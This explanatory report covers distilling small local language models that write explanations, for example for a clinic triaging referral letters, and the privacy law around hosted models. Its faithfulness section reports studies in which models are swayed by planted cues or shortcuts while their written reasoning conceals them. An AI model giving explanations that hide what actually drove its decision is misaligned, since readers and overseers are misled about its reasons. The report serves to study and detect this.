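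In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to mark English essays and explain the marks, using explanations written by GPT-4 as training data. Crowd workers compared 20 of Llama's explanations with GPT-4's and preferred Llama's in 7 cases and GPT-4's in 5, with 8 ties. Twenty pairs are too few to show that the explanations are equally good, but they make a very large gap unlikely.

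The same project found that a student model's marks can get worse when it also learns to explain them. Xiao and colleagues measured agreement with human markers using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. On a public set of essays, the student scored 0.66 when it learned to give marks alone, but 0.57 when it learned to give the mark and the explanation in one output. They suspect that training treats the mark as ordinary text, so it has little influence beside a long explanation. Using a small separate classifier for the marks raised the score to 0.72. On a second set of essays, adding explanations lowered the score only from 0.75 to 0.73. If the clinic's student has to decide on urgency as well as explain it, the staff should check whether learning to explain makes its decisions worse.

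LinkedIn also separates the two tasks. *LANTERN* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, which rates how well a member fits a job and, on request, explains the rating line by line. A proprietary model wrote the original explanations, and expert annotators kept only the good ones. LinkedIn trained its own seven-billion-parameter model on these, then used that model to train smaller ones.

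Fu and colleagues report that human evaluators found the distilled model as good as the proprietary teacher, or in some cases slightly better, but they give no figures for this comparison. They attribute the result to the narrow, repetitive task and to filtering the training data, which removed many of the teacher's mistakes before the student could learn them. On ROUGE-1, students with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.79 and 0.78, while one with 0.5 billion scored only 0.71. Training a 3-billion-parameter model first and using it to train the smallest one raised the smallest model's score to 0.77. This intermediate step did not help the 1.5-billion-parameter student.

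Job applications rose by 0.24% after LinkedIn introduced the system. This increase is weak evidence about the explanations, because members see the rating by default and ask for an explanation only about one-thirtieth as often.

### Results with newer small models

The smallest student model with good evidence behind it has 0.8 billion parameters. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes a system at Preply, an online language-tutoring company. The system marks each use of 34 grammar concepts in what a learner said in a lesson as right or wrong, and writes a short explanation of each mistake. The teacher was GPT-5.4, and the students were the 0.8-billion and four-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5.

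GPT-5.5 first graded the explanations, accepting 99% of the teacher's, 95% of the larger student's and 94% of the smaller one's. A human reviewer then checked every explanation, and another settled the disagreements. After this review, about 95% of each system's explanations were acceptable, with no significant difference between the systems. The apparent loss of four or five points came from GPT-5.5's grading. The standard was fairly generous, since "acceptable" included explanations that were useful but weak as teaching. Ranking the systems' explanations, as in the compiler-error study, might still have shown a difference between them.

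An explanation is useful only if the model finds the mistake. On a test set rich in learners' errors, the 0.8-billion-parameter student exactly matched 81% of the human annotations in concept, marked words and verdict. GPT-5.4 matched 59% with a long prompt, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol matched 72%. For genuine mistakes alone, the student matched 69%. In the other cases, it missed the mistake, misclassified it or marked slightly different words.

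The student did better than its teacher because of how Celikik and colleagues prepared the data. They had GPT-5.4 recheck its own annotations with the help of a grammar program, discarded those that broke fixed rules, and added artificial examples of rare concepts. A student trained on the teacher's unchecked annotations reproduced 41% of the human ones, which is worse than the teacher and about half of what the same small model achieved with better data.

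Elsewhere, a four-billion-parameter model has been too small. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, trained two Qwen3 models to decide whether a home-care agency should contact a particular caregiver about a shift. The teacher was GPT-5.4-nano, a light commercial model, and the training data was 11,621 of its recorded decisions with their reasons. A professional scheduler then judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made which decision. From these, Wang estimated the accuracy of each model over the whole test set:

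| Model | Accuracy | Malformed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano (teacher) | 86.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 70.5% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 79.7% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 88.8% | 0% |

The trained Qwen3-8B may have outperformed its teacher because the teacher was inconsistent. When Wang ran the same prompts through GPT-5.4-nano again, it repeated its decision only 73% of the time. A student trained on thousands of such decisions tends to learn the typical decision, which removes some of the randomness. But the student also approved more caregivers whom the scheduler would have rejected, 27% compared with the teacher's 20%. The evidence comes from a single scheduler, who rated the decisions but not the written reasons.

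The evidence from other projects with eight-billion-parameter student models is more about marks than explanations. In *When Rubrics Change*, a trained Llama-3.1-8B marked essays about as well as GPT-5-mini and less accurately than GPT-5. In *Semantic Grading of Written Answers in Low-Resource Language Bangla* (2026), training cut Qwen3-8B's average error against human marks from 1.17 to 0.73. An automatic score for the quality of its written reasoning rose only from 0.458 to 0.471, so better marking doesn't necessarily come with better explanations.

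Some comparisons are inconclusive. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter models on 3,800 examples of coaching for dental hygiene trainees, all written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five LLM judges scored the two models on seven measures, none of which clearly separated them. No dental hygiene expert has graded the answers, so nobody knows how good either model is.

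### Memory and speed

The parameters of a model take up

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

because a byte has eight bits.

| Model size | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1.6 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB |

Real files are slightly larger than their calculated sizes. The browser versions of Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B should take up 1.9 and 4 gigabytes, but Kotalwar and colleagues report downloads of 2 and 4.2 gigabytes. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The amount grows with the length of the text and the number of requests the model handles at once.

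A model that fits in memory can still be slow. With Llama-3-8B running in the browser, a hint took 28 seconds on a $3,500 laptop, 129 seconds on a $1,100 laptop, and more than ten minutes on an older $850 laptop. Phi-3 took 20 seconds, 54 seconds and about five minutes on the same machines. GPT-4 took 34 seconds. The model had to attempt three repairs of the pupil's program before giving each hint, so a two-sentence explanation of a letter should take much less time.

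### When a larger untrained model is the better choice

The clinic could skip distillation and give its criteria to a larger open-weight model in a prompt. The compiler-error study is good evidence for this option. Its raters ranked the untrained Qwen3-32B better on average than the trained Qwen3-4B (3.62 against 4.12), and they preferred the small trained model for 48% of compile-time errors and 40% of run-time errors. At 4 bits, the larger model's parameters fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, with some room left for the letters. If the model is slow, a clinic with several hundred letters a week could run it overnight.

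This approach needs no teacher and no training data, and the clinic can change the model's behaviour by editing the prompt. Wang reports that an early version of the scheduling system approved only 2 of 49 caregivers because it treated mild preferences as absolute rules, and a one-line change to the prompt raised the number to 40. With a trained student, the agency would have had to produce new examples and retrain it. A clinic whose referral criteria are still changing should therefore start with a prompt, even if it plans to distil later.

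However, a large model isn't necessarily safe without further training. In *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, Lanter, Masel and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models and two open-weight models running in their hospital on 20 invented questions from orthopaedic patients. Two specialist surgeons and two surgeons in training scored the answers from 0 to 1 without knowing which model had written them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 0.949, GPT-5 0.937, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) 0.873, and the Swiss open-weight model Apertus (70 billion) 0.693. At least one reviewer found harmful content in 9 of Apertus's 20 answers and invented information in 11. Such ratings were rare for the other three models.

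GPT-OSS might be good enough for a clinic that reviews every answer, though its parameters alone need about 60 gigabytes. Apertus clearly isn't, despite being more than twice the size of Qwen3-32B. Lanter and colleagues expect that a smaller local model trained on orthopaedic guidelines could do better than a general commercial one, but they haven't tested this. A clinic can find out which models are good enough by having nurses read a hundred explanations from each.

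Training a small student is the better choice when hardware is modest, when there are many requests, or when output must follow conventions that are hard to put into a prompt. Preply's system meets the last two conditions. Its small student cost about a sixteenth as much to run as GPT-5.4, and it followed the company's annotation rules better than GPT-5.6 Sol did with those rules in its prompt. Before training, the same model was unusable because at least three-quarters of its replies didn't follow the required format.

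A clinic could also combine the two approaches. Since the untrained Qwen3-32B nearly matched GPT-4.1, Lee Solano and colleagues suggest that it could replace GPT-4.1 as the teacher. The clinic could borrow or rent a larger machine for a few days, install it on site, have Qwen3-32B explain the real letters, and train a four-billion-parameter student for everyday use. Elaraby and colleagues' results on legal summaries suggest that using an open-weight teacher need not lower quality, but nobody has yet tried swapping teachers this way for explanations.

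## Are the explanations true to the decisions they explain?

An explanation can convince a reader and get every fact about the patient right, yet give the wrong reason for the decision. Suppose the clinic's student decides whether each letter is urgent and explains its decision. For one letter it writes, "Urgent, because the patient has had trouble swallowing for six weeks and has lost seven kilograms." A nurse finds this sensible, so the explanation is plausible. Both facts are in the letter, so it is also grounded. But suppose most of the urgent letters in the training set came from one surgery, Hill Road, and the student learned to mark any letter with that letterhead as urgent. Then the explanation isn't faithful, because the symptoms played no part in the decision.

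The nurse could discover this by editing the letter. If removing the symptoms leaves the mark at "urgent" but changing the letterhead turns it to "routine", the letterhead determined the mark.

The explanation "The patient has lost nine kilograms" would be just as plausible, but it would be ungrounded. "Urgent, because the letter came from Hill Road" would be grounded and faithful, though no nurse would accept it as a reason. It would also be the most useful explanation the student could write, because it would reveal that the student was judging urgency by where the letter came from.

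*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Nobody has a written record of that process, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. One observer sees the model's answer and its explanation, another sees only the answer, and both predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. A nurse who believed the explanation about swallowing would wrongly predict "routine" for the letter without symptoms.

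Such tests are only proxies for faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no gold-standard measure exists when the model's true reasoning is unknown, and Dhaini and colleagues found that two published measures can disagree substantially about which explanations are faithful. The clinic would learn more from editing its own letters than from a single published score.

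### What imitation rewards

The training loss adds up how improbable each of the teacher's words was under the student model, regardless of how the student reached its decision. If every training letter with alarming symptoms came from Hill Road, and no other letter did, a student that used the symptoms and a student that used the letterhead could produce the same text with the same probabilities. Their losses would be identical, so training would not favor the student that used the symptoms.

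The teacher's text isn't a record of the student's reasons. When the teacher explains a nurse's mark, it writes a guess about the nurse's reasons. In early experiments for *JPO* (2026), which trains a seven-billion-parameter model to predict criminal judgments, the teacher saw the correct judgment and wrote explanations that reasoned backwards from it. The team then rewrote the prompt so that the teacher had to reason forwards from the facts. To compare the two, they edited cases and counted how often the trained model changed its cited article, charge or sentence in the direction the law would require. The model trained on backward explanations did so 60% of the time, and the one trained on forward reasoning did so much more often. A clinic that has to show the teacher the mark could at least require it to start from the letter and the written criteria.

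Distillation also copies the teacher's way of reasoning only in part. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared a student of 0.5 billion parameters with its teacher on school mathematics problems. The similarity score for their reasoning was 51.4% after distillation, up from 47.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Larger students gained less, perhaps because they developed their own strategies.

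A reader can't easily detect the difference from an explanation's tone. Jiang and colleagues' student model for medicine used cautious words such as "may" about as often after distillation as before, although it made far more factual errors. Within a single explanation, a hedged step was still about 23 percentage points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, so the hedging helped to identify errors. But a doctor who had learned how much to trust the model's hedging before distillation would trust the model too much afterward.

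### Does it help to explain first?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the two orders of answer and explanation *predict-then-explain* and *explain-then-predict*. The explanation can influence the answer only in the second order, and in distilled models it often does.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school reasoning and graduate-level science. Three had learned from the long written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The team compared each model's immediate answer with its answer after reasoning. Those three changed their answer in 65% of cases, often correcting a mistake, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

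The team then planted cues. One was a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thought the answer was X, a randomly chosen option. Another was a hidden field in the question's formatting that listed X as the answer. When a cue changed a model's answer, GPT-4.1 checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. In the two smaller distilled models, reasoning that never acknowledged the cue often still raised the model's confidence in the planted answer as it went along, so it helped to produce the answer. In the clinic, the Hill Road letterhead could similarly lead the student to write only about alarming symptoms, and that one-sided text could then lead it to "urgent".

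These students had learned from long reasoning, so a student that writes only two sentences may depend less on what it writes. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compared explaining before answering with explaining afterwards in general-purpose models. In one kind of test, the researchers inserted a word, such as "wildly" in a sentence about opening a door, and checked whether a change in the model's answer also showed up in its explanation. Explaining first did not make the explanations more faithful, perhaps because the models could do these tasks without reasoning in advance. The same may be true of marking a typical referral letter.

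Models also vary widely in how often they acknowledge using a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models in 41,832 runs with six kinds of hint, and the models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged hints that put social pressure on them least often, with a rate of 53.9% for hints about what the user believes. Only a fraction of the acknowledgements appeared in the final answers, and the rest were in the longer reasoning that preceded those answers. If the clinic's student model writes such reasoning, the clinic should store it.

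### Training on pairs that differ in one fact

A more direct remedy is to include training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Counterfactual training, described earlier, pairs a misleading explanation with the answer it supports. *VeriSpoof* (2026) applies it to a model that detects synthetic speech and reports which part of a recording is fake. In 20% of the examples with explanations, the team reversed the reported location and trained the model only on the decision that followed. They then tested it with kinds of edits that weren't used in training, to check whether the decision changes when the location is changed and stays the same when an irrelevant remark is changed. This method trains the model to base its decision on the explanation, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation matches the recording.

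In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student model's answers depend on the source document. For each question about a scientific paper, they changed one fact in the paper so that it supported a different answer, and updated every other mention of that fact. Then they asked a four-billion-parameter student the same question about both versions. In the table, "kept old answer" is the share of questions that the student answered correctly for the original paper and then answered the same way for the changed one.

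| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Kept old answer | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| Teacher's reasoning and answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| Teacher's feedback on student's attempts | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Same feedback, paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

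Every kind of training made the student more accurate on the original papers but less responsive to the contents of the paper it was given. The clinic's plan is closest to training on the teacher's reasoning and answers, which raised the share of old answers by almost half. When the team deleted the necessary evidence, students trained with the teacher's feedback were also less likely than the untrained student to recognise that they couldn't answer (14.4% against 22.0%).

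The teacher's feedback did more damage where the untrained student already strongly favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. In those cases it increased the share of original answers by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 5 where the student had little preference. A clinic's student could make the same mistake with a letter that describes trouble swallowing and then adds that last week's endoscopy was normal.

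Xu and colleagues reduced the effect by training on both versions of each paper together and adding a penalty for each version:

penalty = max(0, 0.2 − score of the right answer + score of the other version's answer)

An answer's score is the average log-probability the student gives its tokens. Suppose the clinic pairs a letter that describes alarming symptoms with a copy that leaves them out. For the original, the student scores "urgent" at −0.3 and "routine" at −0.7, so the penalty is max(0, 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.7) = 0. For the copy, the student scores "routine" at −0.6 and "urgent" at −0.4, so the penalty is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.4. A student that ignores the symptoms and gives both letters the same scores can't avoid a penalty. In four combinations of dataset and student size, the method recovered 54% to 66% of the lost accuracy on edited papers and kept 80% to 85% of the gain on the originals.

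Showing the teacher the exact passage that determined the answer worked even better. Accuracy rose to 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones, and the share of old answers fell to 14.8%, below the untrained student's. Both methods use the teacher's probabilities, which a commercial model may not provide. Training on just the correct answers to paired papers requires only text. A student trained this way kept the old answer 25.3% of the time, slightly less often than with the full method, but was less accurate. The clinic could therefore write two versions of a few hundred invented letters and have the teacher explain both.

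*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instead uses the observer test for training. The researchers insert a cue into a question, such as the user's opinion of the answer. Another language model reads the student's reasoning and predicts what the student would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as a good training example if the prediction is right and a bad one if it is wrong. The researchers keep six kinds of cue out of training and use them only for testing, to check that the student hasn't merely learned to mention the training cues.

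### Explaining a statistical estimate

Pan and colleagues built their method around checking each explanation against the calculation it describes. They used survey data on 9,167 American high-school pupils to estimate how much passing an advanced mathematics course raises a pupil's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. Their statistical model, an X-learner, uses 17 characteristics of the pupil and the school to estimate each pupil's gain.

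A second program splits each estimate into a baseline, contributions and a remainder, as in the college example near the start, and adds a joint contribution from one pair of characteristics. It lists the contributions from largest to smallest, stopping when they cover 90% of the total or when it has listed five. A hosted model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then writes up the list in prose. To prevent it from inventing a mechanism, it may add only the numbers and stock phrases derived from the statistical model, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits".

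An automatic audit then checks that the contributions add up to the estimate, that the prose mentions each listed characteristic with its value and contribution, and that every number in the prose comes from the list. Texts that fail go back for repair, and only texts that pass become training data. The student model, the small Gemma 4, receives only the pupil's characteristics and has to produce the sum, the estimate, the explanation and a recommendation from them.

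For one pupil, the statistical model started from the average gain. Three contributions lowered it, and two others and the remainder raised it, which gave

0.2289 − (0.0463 + 0.0409 + 0.0156) + (0.0382 + 0.0306 + 0.0201) = 0.2150

so the course should raise this pupil's chance of enrolling by 21.5 percentage points. The pupil was not in the student model's training data. The table compares the two calculations.

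| Term | Statistical model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | +0.2289 | +0.2289 |
| Catholic or other private school | −0.0463 | −0.0463 |
| High mathematics score | −0.0409 | not cited |
| Low socioeconomic status | +0.0382 | +0.0383 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +0.0306 | +0.0306 |
| Male | not cited | +0.0147 |
| Mathematics score and school climate together | −0.0156 | +0.0731 |
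| Remainder | +0.0201 | −0.0101 |
| Estimated gain | +0.2150 | +0.3292 |

The student's numbers also add up exactly. But it reported that the combination of mathematics score and school climate was the main reason the pupil would benefit, when the statistical model had found that this combination slightly reduced the benefit. Pan and colleagues note that the error in this pupil's estimate was larger than usual for the student. The example shows the limit of the audit. The audit compares the student's prose with the student's own sum, so a wrong sum can pass if the prose matches it. Pan and colleagues call it a faithfulness audit, but in the terms used here this part of it tests grounding. Showing that the sum produced the estimate would take a further test, such as changing the pupil's mathematics score and checking whether the sum and the estimate both change as the statistical model predicts.

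Real data can't show how often such estimates are wrong, because nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without the course. Pan and colleagues therefore simulated pupils whose true gains they knew, and made only three of the 21 characteristics affect the gain. They trained student models on either the true gains or realistic estimates from the X-learner, in one simulation where 97% of pupils benefited from the course and another where about 73% did.

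| | 97% benefit, true gains | 97% benefit, realistic estimates | 73% benefit, true gains | 73% benefit, realistic estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true gain | 0.925 | 0.723 | 0.910 | 0.729 |
| Irrelevant factors among those cited | 0% | 26.3% | 0% | 26.3% |
| Texts that passed the audit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Harmed pupils advised to enrol | 28.9% | 100% | 2.8% | 36.5% |

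With perfect information, the student learned the task well. With realistic estimates, about a quarter of the factors it cited had nothing to do with the gain, and the audit's pass rate did not change. Most of this error came from the statistical model, which itself cited irrelevant factors about 25% of the time. The student's estimates were closer to the truth than the statistical model's (a correlation of 0.723 versus 0.654), probably because splitting and relearning the estimates smoothed out some noise.

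The advice to harmed pupils is more worrying. When 97% of pupils benefited, the X-learner recommended the course to 92.6% of those it would harm, and the student model recommended it to all of them. Even the student model trained on the true gains gave the wrong advice to 28.9% of them, which only distillation could have caused. Its training data contained few harmed pupils. Overall, 98.2% of its decisions were right, but recommending the course to everyone would have been right 97.1% of the time.

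The results on the real survey followed the same pattern. Of the student's explanations for 1,834 test pupils, 98.8% passed the audit, and the failures were minor slips, such as using "raises" for a small negative contribution. The student's explanations gave the same leading factor as the statistical model for 81% of pupils. But the statistical model recommended against enrolling for 34 pupils, and the student recommended enrolling for all 34. Its decisions matched the statistical model's 98.1% of the time, the same rate as a rule that always recommends enrolling. Some of the 34 recommendations against enrolling may have been noise, so it isn't known how many pupils would have received bad advice.

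In a further simulation, a larger student didn't help much, because it was mainly the X-learner that pulled extreme estimates towards the average. Pan and colleagues recommend comparing any reported accuracy with the accuracy of always choosing the most common decision. If only 3% of the clinic's letters are urgent, the clinic should also report errors on urgent letters separately and include extra urgent letters in training.

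The hosted model wrote about 7,300 accepted texts for under $4, and training took about 35 minutes on a high-end laptop. The 3.6-gigabyte version stores each of the student model's parameters in 4 bits. The 16-bit version takes about ten seconds to produce one pupil's estimate and explanation.

### Describing the smallest change

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "If the patient had lost two kilograms instead of seven, the referral would have been routine." A program can find such a change by altering the input until the decision changes. The central claim is then true of the decision model because the program has tested it, and the language model only has to put it into words.

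In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues trained small models to do this for two decision trees. One predicted from census records whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, and the other predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In their method, a student of 0.5 billion parameters writes three drafts, and a student of 3 billion compares them and writes a final version. Each text comes with a structured list of the characteristics that changed, with their old and new values. The table gives the share of lists that were entirely correct.

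| System | Census | Titanic |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 32 billion | 86.5% | 59.0% |
| Trained 0.5-billion student alone | 48.5% | 74.0% |
| Trained 3-billion student alone | 98.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.5-billion drafts, 3-billion final version | 98.0% | 78.0% |

The drafts helped on the Titanic records, but on the census records the 3-billion student did as well without them. Fifteen people rated the texts for clarity and coherence, and gave both the teacher and the two-student method 4.4 out of 5, and the smallest student alone 3.0. The two-student method used about 2.7 times less memory and 62% less energy than the teacher.

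Giorgi and colleagues call their scores measures of faithfulness, but the scores only test grounding, meaning whether the list matches the records. They don't cover the prose. In the published example, one draft gave weight to the person's age, which hadn't changed, and the larger student removed the error. The final version stated that marriage and a white-collar job had a stronger effect together. None of the scores tests this claim about how the decision tree works, although the tree has only four levels and anyone could check the claim by reading the branches.

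### Reasons that a program can verify

For some decisions, a program can compute exactly which facts were enough to settle them. Suppose the clinic's scoring program marks a letter urgent if the patient has trouble swallowing, or if the patient is over 55 and has lost at least five kilograms. A 62-year-old smoker has trouble swallowing and has lost seven kilograms. A set of these facts is *sufficient* if the mark stays "urgent" whatever the other facts are, and *minimal* if leaving out any fact would make it insufficient. All four facts together are sufficient but not minimal, because the smoking makes no difference. The two minimal sufficient sets are the trouble swallowing alone and the age and weight loss together.

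A simple procedure, the *deletion algorithm*, always finds one of them. It starts with all the facts and drops each in turn, using the program to check whether the rest are still sufficient and restoring the fact if they aren't. After one check per fact, the remaining facts are a minimal sufficient reason.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, used such reasons to measure what a small model learns about explaining. Having exact reasons to compare against avoids the need for common faithfulness scores, which a 2026 comparison against known ground truth, cited in the paper, concluded don't measure faithfulness. Their program applies nine rules to ten features of an AI agent's request, such as sending a file to an outside address, to decide whether it is allowed. A model is given one request and the decision, but not the rules. It may then submit up to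 30 queries, either to get the program's decision on an altered request or to check whether a set of features is enough to guarantee the decision.

Without training, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact minimal reason in 58% of 120 cases. Adding one sentence that told it to remove any unneeded feature raised this to 75%. The team then trained copies of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on worked examples from the deletion algorithm or from two larger Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They kept only the Claude examples that ended in an exact answer. They tested the trained copies and Haiku, all with the added sentence, on 64 cases from the original program and on three public programs that the trained copies had never seen.

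| Model | Exact, original program | Exact, unseen programs |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 2,000 algorithm examples | 92% | 48% |
| Student, 148 algorithm examples | 69% | 40% |
| Student, 148 Claude examples | 53% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no training | 81% | 100% |

On the original program, the student trained by the algorithm beat the one trained by Claude in all three repetitions of the training, although each had learned from 148 examples, all of them correct. The Claude-trained student did no better than a simple rule that scored 52% by citing every feature whose change alone would reverse the decision.

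On the unseen programs, the student with 2,000 algorithm examples still gave sufficient reasons 94% of the time, but only about half were minimal. It had learned a routine of about ten checks that suited a program with ten features, and it kept using that routine on a program with three. A nurse reading its explanations couldn't tell the facts that mattered from those that didn't. The clinic could have the same problem when it changes its criteria.

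Rewarding exact answers through reinforcement learning did not fix this. In a run that started from the Claude-trained student, accuracy on the original program rose from 53% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second run, it fell to 6%. An earlier reward that gave more weight to sufficiency had led the student to add unnecessary features to its answers. The reward contained no measurement error, so the problem was the behavior it encouraged.

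The deletion algorithm itself was right every time and needed only ten checks. So if the clinic's marks come from a program it can query, the algorithm can find the reasons without a language model. The student can then put them into a sentence, and a second program can check that the sentence mentions those reasons and no others.

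## What does local hosting protect, and when does data still leave?

The clinic chose a small model so that patients' letters would stay in the building, and they do when the student is in everyday use. The records system sends each letter to the clinic's own server, which returns the explanation, and no outside company receives either. Training is different because the teacher has to read every letter it explains. If the clinic used a commercial teacher and real letters, the company would receive several thousand patients' records. The clinic therefore planned to train on letters it is allowed to share.

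Data can also leave after the student is deployed. If the clinic changes its criteria for urgency, it needs new explanations to retrain the student, and someone in a hurry might send the teacher last month's real letters to get them. Evaluating the student can leak data too, because a hosted LLM judge has to read a letter to grade the explanation of it. So can a backup service or a remote-support contractor that copies the server's logs.

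### What a hosted service can expose

If the clinic sent real letters to a hosted model, the provider would usually keep a copy for a while. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company deletes business customers' requests and the model's replies from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them longer. While the provider has the copy, some of its staff may be able to read it. Microsoft's Azure service let customers opt out of human review, and Šuvalov, Lepson and colleagues (2025) did so in *Using Synthetic Health Care Data to Leverage Large Language Models*, even though the medical notes they sent were artificial. Someone who broke into the provider's logs could take letters from many clinics at once. The servers may also be in another country, where different authorities can demand the data.

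A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its chat logs as evidence. The court refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep everything, but on 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete. Wang noted that OpenAI still hadn't indicated whether it would keep such logs without an order.

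The court refused to narrow the order a few days later, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reported. The two sides then negotiated the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, which ended the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers named, wherever those accounts are.

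For about four and a half months, OpenAI could not delete the covered customers' data as it normally would. The order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to most business customers who used the models through the programming interface (API). It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or to API customers with a "Zero Data Retention" agreement, whose requests OpenAI never stores. If a clinic had sent letters through an ordinary API account that summer, the 30-day limit on storing them would no longer have applied.

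OpenAI says the preserved data is locked away and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access it. But in a separate dispute, the court ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) dates the ruling that upheld this order to 5 January 2026. OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations instead, and Stein rejected its argument that the handover would invade users' privacy, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. Two months later, Wang told the company to produce another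 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### HIPAA, the GDPR and contracts

Health-privacy law doesn't forbid hosted services. The main US law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds clinics, hospitals and insurers, and any *business associate* that handles patient data for them. Hunton's *HHS Releases Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* summarises the health department's 2016 guidance, under which a clinic may store or process patient data with a cloud company if the two sign a business associate agreement. The agreement has to state how the company may use the data and require the company to protect the data.

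The company has the same duties whether or not it looks at the data. Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016) explains that a company storing only encrypted records, without the key, is still a business associate. Health Data Management's *New guidance lays out HIPAA obligations for cloud computing* adds that the rules bind the company even if nobody signed an agreement, and that it must report attempted intrusions as well as successful ones. The clinic is also liable if it skips the agreement. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* mentions an earlier settlement with an organisation that had put the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without one. The guidance is older than today's language models, but it plainly covers a company whose model reads referral letters. The clinic has to trust such a company more than one that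 only stores encrypted records, because the model normally needs decrypted text to work.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the clinic is the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, and the model's provider is a *processor*, which acts for the clinic. Article 28 requires the clinic to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. Their contract must limit the processor to the clinic's documented instructions and require it to keep the data confidential and secure, and to delete or return them when the service ends. Article 9 bans the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as providing medical care. Training a model isn't obviously medical care, so the clinic may need a separate justification. If the data leave the European Economic Area, the clinic also needs a legal basis for the transfer, such as a European Commission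 decision that the country protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses.

There is a good argument that a contract is enough. Many hospitals already keep their records with outside companies under agreements like these, and a large provider can probably afford better security staff than a clinic. The 2025 order partly supports this, because there was nothing to preserve for customers with the strictest agreements. A clinic with such an agreement wouldn't need distillation for privacy, since it could lawfully send every letter to the large model and get better explanations.

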